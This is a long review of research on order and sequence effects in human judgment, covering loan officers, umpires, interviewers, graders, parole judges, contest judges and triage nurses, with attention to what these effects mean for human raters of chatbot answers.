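Under flat pay, loan officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one, which implies that order reversed 2.6% of decisions. Under the other pay schemes, the average effect was close to zero. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the effect was 23 points under flat pay, which implies that order reversed 9% of their decisions, and about 5 points under each of the other schemes. Older officers, more experienced officers and those who spent longer on a file alternated less between approving and rejecting loans.

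The design has a flaw that could produce alternation by itself. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one less likely to be good. By the formula for random orders in the diving finals, the quality of neighbouring loans should have a correlation of −1/5. But officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, so their verdicts followed quality only loosely. With those rates, an unbiased officer's approvals would fall by about 0.6 percentage points after an approval. That is far smaller than the 8-point effect, which barely changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for the true quality of the current loan.

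Officers who worked out that the sessions were balanced could have alternated their verdicts deliberately. But they would have had the most reason to do so when they were paid the most for accuracy, and the effect was weakest then. The experimenters had also told them that the files came at random from a large pool.

There is little support for contrast in this setting. The measure of quality here was the officer's own rating of the previous loan, which should capture how good that loan looked. The rating had no detectable effect on the next decision once the regression included the previous verdict.

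A quota is more plausible than Chen and colleagues allow. Among moderate officers, an approval two files back lowered the chance of another by about as much as an approval one file back, and approvals on both files lowered it by nearly the sum of the two effects. This pattern is what we would expect if officers kept a running total. They knew that about two-thirds of the pool was good, so four approvals out of six was an obvious target. Chen and colleagues reply that officers with more money at stake should have been keener to meet such a target. But an officer on flat pay has less reason to study each file and may rely on the target instead. An officer who imagined the whole session's files being drawn from one urn without replacement would behave the same way, so the data cannot distinguish a quota from that version of the gambler's fallacy.

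### Baseball umpires

When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crossed a zone defined in the rules and a ball otherwise. Pitchers don't choose locations at random, but cameras in every major-league stadium record where each pitch went. Chen and colleagues could therefore compare calls on pitches in the same place, so any remaining effect of the previous call is a mistake.

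In about 1.5 million calls from 2008 to 2012, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call was a strike. The drop was 1.5 points when the two calls were on consecutive pitches, with no swing in between. It was 3.5 points for pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone and only 0.2 points for obvious ones, as the urn model predicts. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another strike after a called strike, which would raise the chance of a second strike call, so their behaviour doesn't explain the drop.

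A quota is an unlikely explanation here, because the rules fix the standard and the latest call mattered more than the one before. Umpires also do not seem to be compensating teams for harsh calls. That would make the effect strongest after a mistake, but it was 1.8 points after correct calls and 0.7 after incorrect ones.

These figures also help separate contrast from a reaction to the verdict itself. Among pitches near the edge, called strikes and called balls crossed the plate in almost the same place, so they barely differed in quality. The effect after such pitches was still 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 after obvious ones. After wrong calls near the edge, where the called strikes had missed the zone and the called balls had crossed it, the effect was 0.8 points in the same direction. Contrast with the previous pitch's true location would have reversed it. Umpires may still contrast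 a pitch with where they believe the last one went, but these data give the clearest support for a reaction to the verdict.

### MBA applicants

Simonsohn and Gino studied 9,323 interviews by 31 admissions interviewers at an American business school. The interviewers met an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. A novice who meets three strong applicants may sensibly conclude that the pool is strong and judge later applicants more strictly, but people who interview hundreds of applicants should learn little about the pool from one morning's interviews.

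From the third interview of the day onwards, each extra point in the average of the day's earlier scores lowered the next score by 0.09 to 0.12 points, depending on the controls. A rise of one standard deviation in that average lowered an applicant's score by about 0.075 points. Offsetting that would have taken 30 more points on the GMAT, a business-school entrance test scored from 200 to 800. When Simonsohn and Gino shuffled each interviewer's applicants across days 100 times, the average coefficient was close to zero, so the regression did not create the link.

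The coefficient grew in size from −0.03 for the second interview of the day to −0.08 for the third and −0.10 for the fourth. Suppose earlier scores are independent with variance σ². If only the last one affects the next score, with effect b, the covariance of the next score with the average of n earlier scores is bσ²/n. The variance of that average is σ²/n, so the coefficient is b however many interviews have taken place. If all earlier scores matter equally, each with effect c, the coefficient is cn and grows in size through the day. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit an effect of the running total of earlier scores better than a constant contrast with the previous applicant.

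Simonsohn and Gino argue against contrast mainly from the interviewers' scores for particular qualities, such as communication skills. They reason that contrast should affect these scores, since an articulate applicant would make the next one seem less articulate, but a quota should not, since nobody keeps one for communication scores. None of the five qualities showed a significant effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coefficient for the average of the five was −0.05, about one standard error from the −0.09 for overall scores. Chen and colleagues also point out that Simonsohn and Gino did not test whether the order of the earlier scores mattered.

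These files also call for caution because they reached Simonsohn through Gino. He wrote about this in 2023 on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report the origin of the data in their joint papers. He found no sign of tampering, but the admissions office no longer had access to the records and could not confirm them.

### Study grants and consulting jobs

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, the source of the study-grant interviews in the previous section, also covers about 8,400 job interviews at a consulting company. Radbruch and Schiprowski measured a candidate's quality using ratings that two other evaluators gave independently, which the evaluator could not influence. Neither organisation set a daily quota.

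If the previous candidate was one standard deviation better by this measure, the current candidate's rating fell by about a quarter as much as one standard deviation of the candidate's own quality would raise it. In the company the proportion was nearly a half. Candidates who followed a yes were about 15% less likely to get a yes for the grant and about 40% less likely to get one for the job. (These are relative changes, unlike the percentage points above.)

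In the grant evaluations, candidates met later also lowered earlier candidates' ratings, because evaluators could revise their marks at the end. The gambler's fallacy cannot explain this effect, but a quota could, if evaluators revised their marks to fit it. Neither a quota nor a comparison with the whole group explains why the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate.

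That extra influence could still come from the verdict, since a candidate whom others rate highly usually gets a yes from this evaluator too. The influence was stronger for similar candidates and weaker after longer breaks, but this doesn't settle whether it comes from the verdict. Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern among asylum judges, and they cite an experiment in which people predicting coin flips were less prone to the gambler's fallacy after the coin had "rested".

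Radbruch and Schiprowski find better evidence for contrast in the separate ratings of particular abilities. The previous candidate's strength in one ability affected the next candidate's rating for that ability more than the ratings for others. An evaluator who only expects a no after a yes has no reason to single out the ability in which the last candidate excelled. Simonsohn and Gino looked for this pattern and did not find it, but they had 31 interviewers, while the grant and company data include more than 2,000. Contrast is therefore the better explanation for the grant and company results, and it may also have contributed to the MBA scores.

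## How the items seen so far set a rater's scale

A rubric only partly defines what each score means. It may describe a 4 out of 5 as "helpful, with minor omissions" without saying which omissions are minor. A rater may therefore use the other answers in the session to set the scale, even if they ignore the previous item and its verdict.

### The range-frequency model

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for this in 1965. His range-frequency model assumes that raters try to do two things at once. They divide the distance between the worst and the best item into equal steps, one for each score, and they try to use every score about equally often. The two aims conflict when most items lie near one end of the range, and the judgment is a compromise:

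J = wR + (1 − w)F.

J runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. R is the item's place in the range, (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest), where x is its quality. F is the share of the other n − 1 items that it ranks above, (rank from the bottom − 1)/(n − 1). The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the range counts.

For example, an answer of quality 60 appears in two sessions of six answers each, with w = 0.5. Its score on a scale from 1 to 7 is 1 + 6J.

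| Qualities in the session | R | F | J | Score of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.69 | 5.1 |
| 20, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.3 |

The worst and best answers are equally good in both sessions, so R doesn't change. Only the rank of the answer with a quality of 60 differs, and that moves its score by 1.8 points, from above the middle of the scale to below it. Changing the range can have a similar effect. If the best answer in the first session had a quality of 65 instead of 90, R would be 40/45, or 0.89, and the same answer would score 6.1, about a point higher than before.

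Experiments support both parts of the formula. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reviews this work and reports that people evaluate a product differently when researchers stretch the range by adding one that costs more than all the others. The same happens when researchers keep the range fixed and add several products close in value to the one being evaluated.

In this model, ratings depend on which items are in the session but not on their order. This is a problem for a project that has raters score model A in one session and model B in another. If each of B's answers is exactly 10 points better than the matching answer from A, every R and every F stays the same, and the two models get the same average score. If the sessions share their worst and best qualities, as in the table, the gap between the averages is w times what it would be if raters used only the range. The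 two sessions above would average 3.7 and 4.5, whereas a rater who used only the range would give them 3.4 and 5.1. The ranking within each session is still correct, but comparisons between sessions and decisions at a fixed cut-off are distorted.

The formula doesn't show whether context changes how an item looks to the rater or only where the rater puts the boundaries between scores. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes relevant experiments on colours. Changing how often blue items appeared shifted the point at which people called a colour blue. Both the range-frequency model and a rival model of how people set their criteria could predict the size and timing of the shift. In another task, people judged how similar the colours were without naming any category. Their judgments differed depending on whether the set was split equally between two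 categories or had 90% of its items from one. At least for colours, context seems to change more than how people use labels.

### Before the rater knows the range

The formula needs a set of items, so it breaks down at the start of a session. For the first item, the worst and the best are the same, so R and F are both 0/0. Once there are two items, the better one gets the top score and the worse one the bottom score, however small the gap between them. If the items come in random order, the nth item is the best or worst so far with probability 2/n. A rater who relied on the session alone would therefore give the fifth item an extreme score 40% of the time.

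Real judges seem instead to avoid extreme scores early on. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, attribute this to the need for calibration, which means working out how to translate performances into the available scores. Until judges have done this, they want to leave room for better and worse performances. A professor can do so by giving the first student a B, C or D. A professor who gives the first student an A has no higher grade left for a much better student later, and one who fails the first student has to fail everyone who does equally badly or be inconsistent.

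A simple formula captures the idea. Let q be the score an item would get from a judge who knows the range, and m the middle of the scale. Early in the sequence the item gets

m + k(q − m),

where k starts below 1 and approaches 1 as the judge learns the range. If k is 0.6 at the start of a session on a five-point scale, an answer that deserves a 5 gets 4.2 and one that deserves a 1 gets 1.8. The answer about storing rice, on the border between 2 and 3, hardly moves.

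Unkelbach and Memmert expect the effect to be stronger when quality is hard to assess, when more depends on the judgment and when the series is long. They expect none for running times, which judges only have to read off a clock. They argue that length matters because the first performance is less likely to be among the extremes of a long series. This holds if the judge reserves the top score for the single best performance. The best of the first t performances out of n has a t/n chance of being the best overall, which is one in eight for the first of 8 and one in 200 for the first of 200. But if a rubric sets a standard that 5% of answers meet, the first answer has a 5% chance of meeting it however many follow, so a rater with a clear rubric has no good reason to avoid giving extreme scores early.

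### Oral examinations, fouls and a single gymnast

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Unkelbach and his colleagues with videos of real university oral examinations. Eighty-five students and 16 professors graded series of six examinations, in which good or poor performances came first or fifth. Both students and professors graded good performances lower, and poor ones higher, when they came first. Nobody gave an A to a good performance that came first, but 11.5% of judges gave one when it came fifth. The share of judges who failed a poor performance rose from 22.4% when it came first to 30.6% when it came fifth. If about half of the 101 judges graded poor performances in each position, that rise amounts to only four people, so the overall grades are better evidence than the number of fails.

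By the fifth examination, however, the judges had also watched four others. Those four could have made a good performance look better by contrast, or shown the judges what range to expect. *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?* (Zorn and Unkelbach, 2023) discusses contrast and calibration as explanations of the same effects.

Another rival explanation is decision by sampling, the theory that people judge an item by its rank among the examples that come to mind. At the start of a football match, a referee can compare a foul only with fouls remembered from earlier matches, some of them terrible. Later, the referee compares it with the fouls in this match, which probably include nothing so bad. A foul worse than 80% of those in memory may be worse than 95% of those in the match, and so look more serious in the second half. By the same reasoning, a good performance should look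 better late in a series, so the theory makes the same prediction as the calibration account.

Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, separated the effect of expecting more items from the effect of having seen earlier ones. Everyone in their experiment judged the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. In a group of 21 who expected to judge only that performance, 12 chose "bad" or "good". In a group of 20 who expected to judge a series of eight, only 5 did. Neither group had seen an earlier performance, so earlier items cannot explain the gap. But the groups were small, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty. If the result holds, a rater's first score of the day can depend on how many answers the rater expects to see.

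Evidence from football is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Across 1,836 matches in Germany's top league, referees showed far fewer yellow cards (official warnings) in the first 15 minutes than in later periods. Early play may simply be less rough, so German referees in an experiment judged ten recorded fouls, chosen so that about half deserved a card. Referees who saw the fouls as a series in match order gave cards for 36.4% of them, compared with 47.3% for those who judged each foul on its own in random order. The first group may have been saving cards for worse fouls, as the calibration account implies. It may also have been judging as referees do in real matches, where an early card affects how players behave for the rest of the game.

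### Contests in which later performers score higher

In many contests, later contestants tend to get higher marks. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that marks rose steadily with starting position in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure-skating championships. Joustra and colleagues list similar findings from synchronized swimming, a piano competition and the *Idol* talent shows. In the German version of the TV show *Come Dine With Me*, five people take turns hosting dinner, and over 210 weeks the Monday host won much less often than the others. Unkelbach and Memmert report that chance decided who cooked on which day.

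Counts of winners can make the evidence from such contests look stronger than it is. In *Important Eurovision research*, Dean quotes a newspaper report that gives the first Eurovision act a 6% chance of winning and the last act 13%, based on results from 1957 to 2003. Over 47 annual contests, those percentages amount to about three wins for the first act and six for the last.

The gymnastics results are mixed. *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* (Morgan and Rotthoff, 2014) used data from the 2009 World Championships, where later gymnasts scored higher. Rotthoff traced the disadvantage of competing early to the first session of the day, which held about a quarter of the gymnasts. After that session, starting time made no difference. Judges may have needed a session to settle their scale, but the pattern could also reflect which gymnasts competed early.

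The 2013 championships give a reason to suspect the second explanation. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* again found higher execution scores for later gymnasts, but the link disappeared once the analysis controlled for the difficulty of their routines. In a large random order, difficulty should have little to do with starting position, so controlling for it should change little. The disappearance suggests that gymnasts with harder routines tended to perform later. Morgan and Rotthoff's main finding was that these gymnasts get higher execution scores. They call this a bias, but better gymnasts may both attempt harder routines and perform them better.

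The apparatus finals that Joustra and colleagues studied provide a cleaner test because the gymnasts performed in random order. Women's execution scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations for each later position in the order (standard error 0.018), and men's by 0.006 (standard error 0.015). For women, the total rise from first to eighth position was about 0.3 standard deviations, or between 0.07 and 0.21 points. On the floor, performing three or four positions later raised a score by about a tenth of the usual gap between gold and bronze.

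Joustra and colleagues suggest that women's scores leave more room for bias because judges can also deduct points for artistry, up to 2 out of 10 on the floor. That fits the idea that calibration matters most when quality is hard to assess. But a difference between men and women at least as large as the one observed would arise about one time in ten even if position affected both equally. The gymnasts may also have caused the rise, since those who start late know what score they have to beat.

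Calibration alone doesn't predict that average marks will rise. By the formula above, the average early mark is m + k(q̄ − m), where q̄ is the average mark the field deserves. As k grows, this average rises if q̄ is above the middle of the scale, falls if it is below, and otherwise stays the same. Rising marks at a championship fit this account because finalists are mostly good, but marks should fall in a queue of mostly bad chatbot answers. A better sign of calibration would be a growing spread, with more very high and very low marks late in the sequence.

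The Eurovision results also pose a problem for the calibration account. If judges avoid extremes to keep their options open, they should stop doing so when they can score everyone at the end. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence from an oral-examination experiment that the effect disappears in that case. But Marris (2005), in *Compete last, finish first*, notes that Eurovision juries gave all their marks at the end until the mid-1970s, and Bruine de Bruin found that marks rose with position under that system too. Bruine de Bruin's explanation is that jurors judge each song as they hear it, whatever the official procedure. Unkelbach and Memmert allow for this, since a juror who privately settles on a cautious mark for the first song may not revise it enough later. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the timing of the scores a weaker test of the theory.

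### What the rival explanations predict for weak items

Bruine de Bruin has suggested that judges compare each performer with earlier ones and give most weight to what is new. In a strong field the new features are mostly good, so later performers gain. The decision researcher Dan Ariely told Marris that marks may well fall over the sequence when faults stand out more than merits. A further problem with this explanation is that Bruine de Bruin found a steady rise in marks. If judges compare each performer only with the one before, everyone except the first should gain equally, so marks would rise only once, after the first performance.

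Rotthoff instead proposes that, because execution scores are capped at 10, judges hold back their highest marks until late in the competition in case a better gymnast is still to come. This explanation resembles calibration at the top of the scale, but it gives judges no reason to be lenient to weak performers at the start.

In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema propose that judging gets easier with practice, and that people mistake this ease for a quality of the items. They found that ratings rose in several settings, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*. In 5,511 scores from *Dancing With the Stars*, the three regular judges became more generous over 20 seasons. In 991 university course sections, the average grade rose from a B+ to an A− as the same teacher repeated a course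 about 20 times. Neither trend seemed to come from better dancers or students.

The experiment is the more convincing part, because the items themselves could not improve. O'Connor and Cheema had 168 students rate ten short stories over two weeks, reading one a day in random order. Ratings tended to rise from each story to the next. The students also found the task easier, quicker and more enjoyable as they went on, but didn't think they had become more generous. In a further study, the feeling of ease statistically accounted for part of the rise. The evidence that ease caused the rise is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself, because other things also change with practice.

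The explanations differ most clearly in what happens to a weak item that moves from the start of a sequence to the end.

| Explanation | Strong item, moved to the end | Weak item, moved to the end | A further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Higher | Lower | Expecting a series is enough to change the first score |
| Decision by sampling | Higher | Lower | Expecting a series makes no difference |
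| Weight on new features | Higher if its merits stand out | Lower if its faults stand out | The first item has nothing to gain or lose by comparison |
| Holding back top marks | Higher | Little change | Weaker on a scale with no maximum |
| Growing ease | Higher | Higher | Practice raises scores even in a random order |
| Performers do better later | Higher | Higher | Disappears when judges score recordings |

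Results from most contests cannot separate these explanations, because few of the performers are weak and the judges see each performance only once. In the oral-examination experiments, poor performances appeared at both ends of a series, and judges marked them lower at the end than at the start. This supports the first two explanations and counts against growing ease as the main influence within a short session. Growing ease could still matter over longer periods, since O'Connor and Cheema found their effect across days, semesters and seasons, and six examinations may give judges too little practice for it to appear.

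*Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023), a study of legal decisions, reports results that neither account fully explains. Decisions became more lenient later in the sequence, and the effect was stronger among experienced decision-makers. If growing ease were the cause, we would expect a weaker effect among experienced people, because they have the least ease left to gain. Calibration could explain the role of experience, since Unkelbach and Memmert think experts may worry more about being consistent. But it predicts more extreme decisions in both directions later in the sequence, so a general move towards leniency would need some other motive.

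Both calibration and growing ease could affect ratings in a long project. On the first day, a rater might give a dangerous chatbot reply a 2 where it deserves a 1, because worse replies may follow. By the third week, the same rater might give a 3 to a mediocre answer that would have received a 2 at the start. Whether the early caution returns every morning depends on whether the rater treats each day as a new series. Unkelbach and Memmert believe that people use obvious units, such as a match or a round of applications, but allow that a referee might see a whole career as one series.

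## Fatigue and time on task

Fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy that comes from time on the task, so three hours of rating should tire a rater about equally whether the answers are excellent or terrible.

Most field research concerns decision fatigue, which *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. According to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning is that hard decisions take effort, prolonged effort feels unpleasant, and people then become less willing to make the effort and rely more on shortcuts.

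They make this precise with rational inattention theory, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. Suppose a rater passes or fails answers, and a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The theory then gives

odds of passing a good answer = p/(1 − p) × e^(1/λ)

odds of passing a bad answer = p/(1 − p) × e^(−1/λ),

where p is the share of all answers that the rater passes and λ is the cost of information. Fatigue raises λ, so verdicts depend less on the answer and more on the rater's usual verdict.

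For example, if 75% of answers deserve a pass and λ is 0.25, the rater passes 76% of all answers, including 5% of the bad ones. If fatigue doubles λ to 0.5, the rater looks more lenient, passing 83% of all answers, including 39% of the bad ones, while failing only 3% of the good ones, up from 0.6%. But if only 25% of answers deserved a pass, the same increase in λ would lower the pass rate from 24% to 17%, making the rater look harsher. A change in the average score is therefore not enough to identify fatigue.

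### Other reasons why scores change over a session

A rater whose standard drifts still reads each answer carefully, but the line between a 2 and a 3 has moved. A rater who is learning gets better at finding faults and applying the rubric. Scores can also change because the items change, for instance if the queue runs from easy prompts to hard ones.

Boredom is hard to separate from fatigue, and Andersson and colleagues count it among the feelings that prolonged effort produces. A bored rater could still judge well but settles for the first score that seems good enough. A bonus for accuracy should therefore quickly make a bored rater more careful, whereas a tired one may still need rest.

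| Explanation | Average score | Spread of scores | Agreement with a fresh, careful rater | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Moves towards the rater's usual score | Narrows if the rater falls back on that score, but can widen if errors are haphazard | Falls | Shorter or longer |
| Drifting standard | Rises or falls | Little change | Same ranking of answers, different scores | Little change |
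| Learning | Rises or falls | Often widens, as scores follow quality more closely | Rises | Shorter |
| Boredom | Moves towards the rater's usual score | Narrows | Falls | Shorter |
| Non-random order | Follows the quality of the items | Follows the items | Little change | Follows the length and difficulty of the items |

Response time is a poor guide to fatigue. Andersson and colleagues point out that tired people may finish sooner because they gather less information, or take longer because they need more time to absorb each piece. Agreement between raters is more useful, but only if the second rater is fresh, because two tired raters who both default to a score of 4 will agree more often than they did before they got tired.

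### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. The judges ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

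Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions wear judges out, and that tired judges leave the prisoner's situation as it is. Refusing seems to have been easier. Favourable rulings averaged 7.4 minutes and 90 written words, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones. However, the study did not measure tiredness. The judges also rested and ate in the same breaks, so the data cannot show whether rest or food mattered.

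The fall to nearly zero exaggerates what happened in a typical session. Sessions varied greatly in length, so few cases came late in the order. Danziger and colleagues left out the last 5% of cases in each session for this reason, but according to their supplement, the drop shrinks from 65 percentage points to about 45 if the graph covers only 80% of the cases.

They also checked whether judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings. Judges who had made a larger share of favourable rulings earlier in the day were more likely to make another, which is evidence against a strong quota. However, a day with unusually deserving prisoners would also produce a positive link and could hide a weak quota.

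### Lawyers and the end of a session

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that the order of cases was not random, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. The boards tried to finish all cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within a session. In their data, prisoners with a lawyer succeeded 35% of the time and those without one 15%. Even a session that began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones would show a drop of 20 points at those rates, so this ordering could explain part of the decline but not all of it.

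Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline stayed the same size.

Glöckner raises a different objection, about how judges decide when to take a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to postpone the cases that would end favourably. The judge can do this without knowing how a case will end, by estimating roughly how long it will take.

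To see how much this could matter, Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. The two kinds of case took 7.37 and 5.21 minutes on average, as in the real data. The simulated judge worked in one-hour sessions, always gave the right verdict and ended a session early if the next case would not fit. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit and 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that the judge still hears is then

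(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%.

The postponed case goes first in the next session, which raises the rate at the start of that session. The rate therefore falls steeply within sessions and recovers after each break, even though the judge never tires.

The weak point is the assumption that judges can foresee how long a case will take. According to Danziger and colleagues, the judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who stops only after a case has run past the time limit. The decline disappeared but returned, at about 15 points, when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases and made each ruling slightly resemble the previous one. Dropping the last cases often removes the one that ran past the limit, which is more likely to be long and favourable.

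Glöckner estimates that these mechanisms could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. They don't explain everything, since the simulated sessions started at about 45% favourable rulings rather than 65%. They also cannot easily explain the high rate at the start of the day, because judges probably rarely postponed a case overnight.

The size of the original effect is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardized difference of 1.96, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Danziger and colleagues had drawn on laboratory research in which mental effort seemed to use up a limited resource. When 23 laboratories repeated one such experiment with 2,142 participants, they found a standardized difference of 0.04, not distinguishable from zero.

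### A second set of parole rulings

Levav and Avnaim-Pesso later returned to the same parole boards with two other researchers and analysed 804 newly collected rulings in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The chance of parole fell from about 60% early in a session to about 30% late in it. Each later position lowered it by 1.4 percentage points (standard error 0.3). This time they kept the last cases of each session and left out postponed decisions, whereas the original study had counted decisions to review a case later as refusals.

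The new data confirm part of the objection about lawyers. Prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer, and those with one were 18 points more likely to get parole. But the 1.4-point estimate already allows for this. When Meier and colleagues reweighted the cases so that lawyers were as common late in a session as early, the results were similar.

Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges postponed long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should take longer, but a case's length had almost no relation to its position. The decline shrank but remained sizeable when the researchers dropped the first three or the last three cases of each session. Judges' choice of when to stop is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in these data.

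This leaves a real but much smaller decline, which might come from fatigue, hunger, mood or some difference between prisoners that the case files do not record. An independent team has not been able to check it, because the researchers had to promise the courts not to distribute the data. The pattern may also be specific to these boards. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges in which earlier applicants were less likely to succeed. If tired judges generally refuse requests, the later applicants should have done worse there too.

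### Marking from A to Z

University coursework provides far more data. Canvas, an online course management system, lists students' work by surname unless the grader changes the order. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied marks from a large American university between 2014 and 2022. Their main sample contains 10 million of the 30 million records. They standardized the marks within each assignment and adjusted for students' backgrounds and earlier grades.

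Work that a grader marked 51st to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. Marks also fell when the grading order had little to do with surnames, so differences between students with early and late names cannot explain the decline. The decline is also the opposite of what calibration predicts for mostly good work. O'Connor and Cheema found that grades rose as teachers repeated a course. Both findings can be true, because a grader can begin each semester more generously than the last and still become stricter within each pile.

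The effect on students with late surnames is smaller than the decline over a whole queue, but its size is unclear. The paper's text gives their loss as about 0.15 standard deviations, while its graph shows a change of no more than about 0.02. The graph is more plausible, because only 3% of the work by students with surnames from U to Z was in positions 51 to 60, and a quarter was among the first ten pieces a grader marked. If marks fall evenly by 0.2 standard deviations over the queue, these students would be only about 0.04 behind those with surnames from A to E. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100, which is also 0.04 standard deviations if marks have a standard deviation of 15 points.

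For some graders who worked from Z to A, the gap reversed and students with late surnames scored higher. These graders chose their own order, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. But the order of marking explains the reversal much better than the names do, because students with late surnames are unlikely to do better work only for graders who start at Z.

Pei and colleagues also used language models to rate the tone and politeness of written comments. Comments on work in positions 51 to 60 were 0.13 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite than those on the first ten pieces, even after adjusting for the mark.

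Graders might give later work lower marks because they have learned to spot more mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue against this because students whose work was graded later asked more questions about their marks and more often requested a regrade, after adjusting for the mark. But students would also do this if graders had become stricter. A student whose essay would have earned 85 early in the queue has reason to object to an 80 at the end, however carefully the grader read it.

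Another weakness of the complaints as evidence is that Pei and colleagues ordered re-marked work by the time of its latest change. A student who complained and received a new mark would move to the end of the order, so complaints could cause late positions rather than the reverse. The comparison between surnames avoids this problem, and it also shows more requests from students with late surnames when graders worked alphabetically, which supports the original interpretation.

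The study gives strong evidence that work graded later gets lower marks, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the cause. Having fresh graders mark the work again would help to identify the cause. If they ranked the late work in the same order as the original graders but gave it higher marks, the original graders had become stricter. If the two rankings were quite different for the late work but matched better for the early work, the original graders had become less accurate.

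### Field tests in medicine and finance

Health care is the most common setting for research on decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including 13 on health care and five on financial analysis. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes earlier findings that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain late in the day. The usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient and keeps the appointment short.

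One of the financial studies in the review has a better measure of quality, because it compares forecasts of company earnings with what the companies actually earned. It covered 605,835 forecasts and found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more of them in a day. This decline cannot be just a change of standard, but it could still reflect the order of the work if analysts left the least predictable companies until last.

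Andersson and colleagues criticise this literature because, in most studies, researchers looked for patterns in existing data without fixing their analysis in advance. The theory also rarely predicts which choice a tired person will make. Researchers have counted refusing parole, prescribing antibiotics and recommending less surgery as signs of fatigue, and each is simple to explain afterwards as the easy option. With so many possible signs, some will appear by chance.

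Andersson and colleagues' own study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before they ran the final analysis. They studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line, who rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. The system assigns calls to available nurses more or less at random, so nurses cannot save certain patients for later. The researchers first explored 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons. They rejected comparisons between times of day because the severity of patients' problems also varies by hour.

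The researchers chose two comparisons. The first compared nurses' ratings while the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, when some nurses had been working for hours and others had just started, but both groups took the same kinds of call. The second compared ratings before and after breaks during busy periods. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating. They also predicted higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient for further care is safer and takes less effort than ruling out a serious problem. Earlier research on health professionals had reported that urgency ratings rose with time since the last break.

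Neither prediction held. Andersson and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was the predicted one.

This is better evidence about fatigue than the parole or grading studies, because nurses with different amounts of work behind them took comparable calls and the researchers had committed to specific predictions. It counts strongly against a large, general tendency for tired professionals to fall back on a default. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a small effect. Their main tests also didn't measure whether the ratings were correct, so haphazard errors in both directions could have gone unnoticed.

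The result may also not carry over to every kind of repetitive judgment. A nurse on the phone has to respond to a worried caller, who will notice if the nurse stops listening, but nobody is waiting for a reply when a grader skims the fiftieth essay or a paid annotator skims the two-hundredth chatbot answer.

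## What order does to people who annotate text and AI outputs

Most research on how order affects annotators, the people who label data for AI projects, is about tweets, translations and images rather than chatbot answers.

### Labels that depend on the previous label

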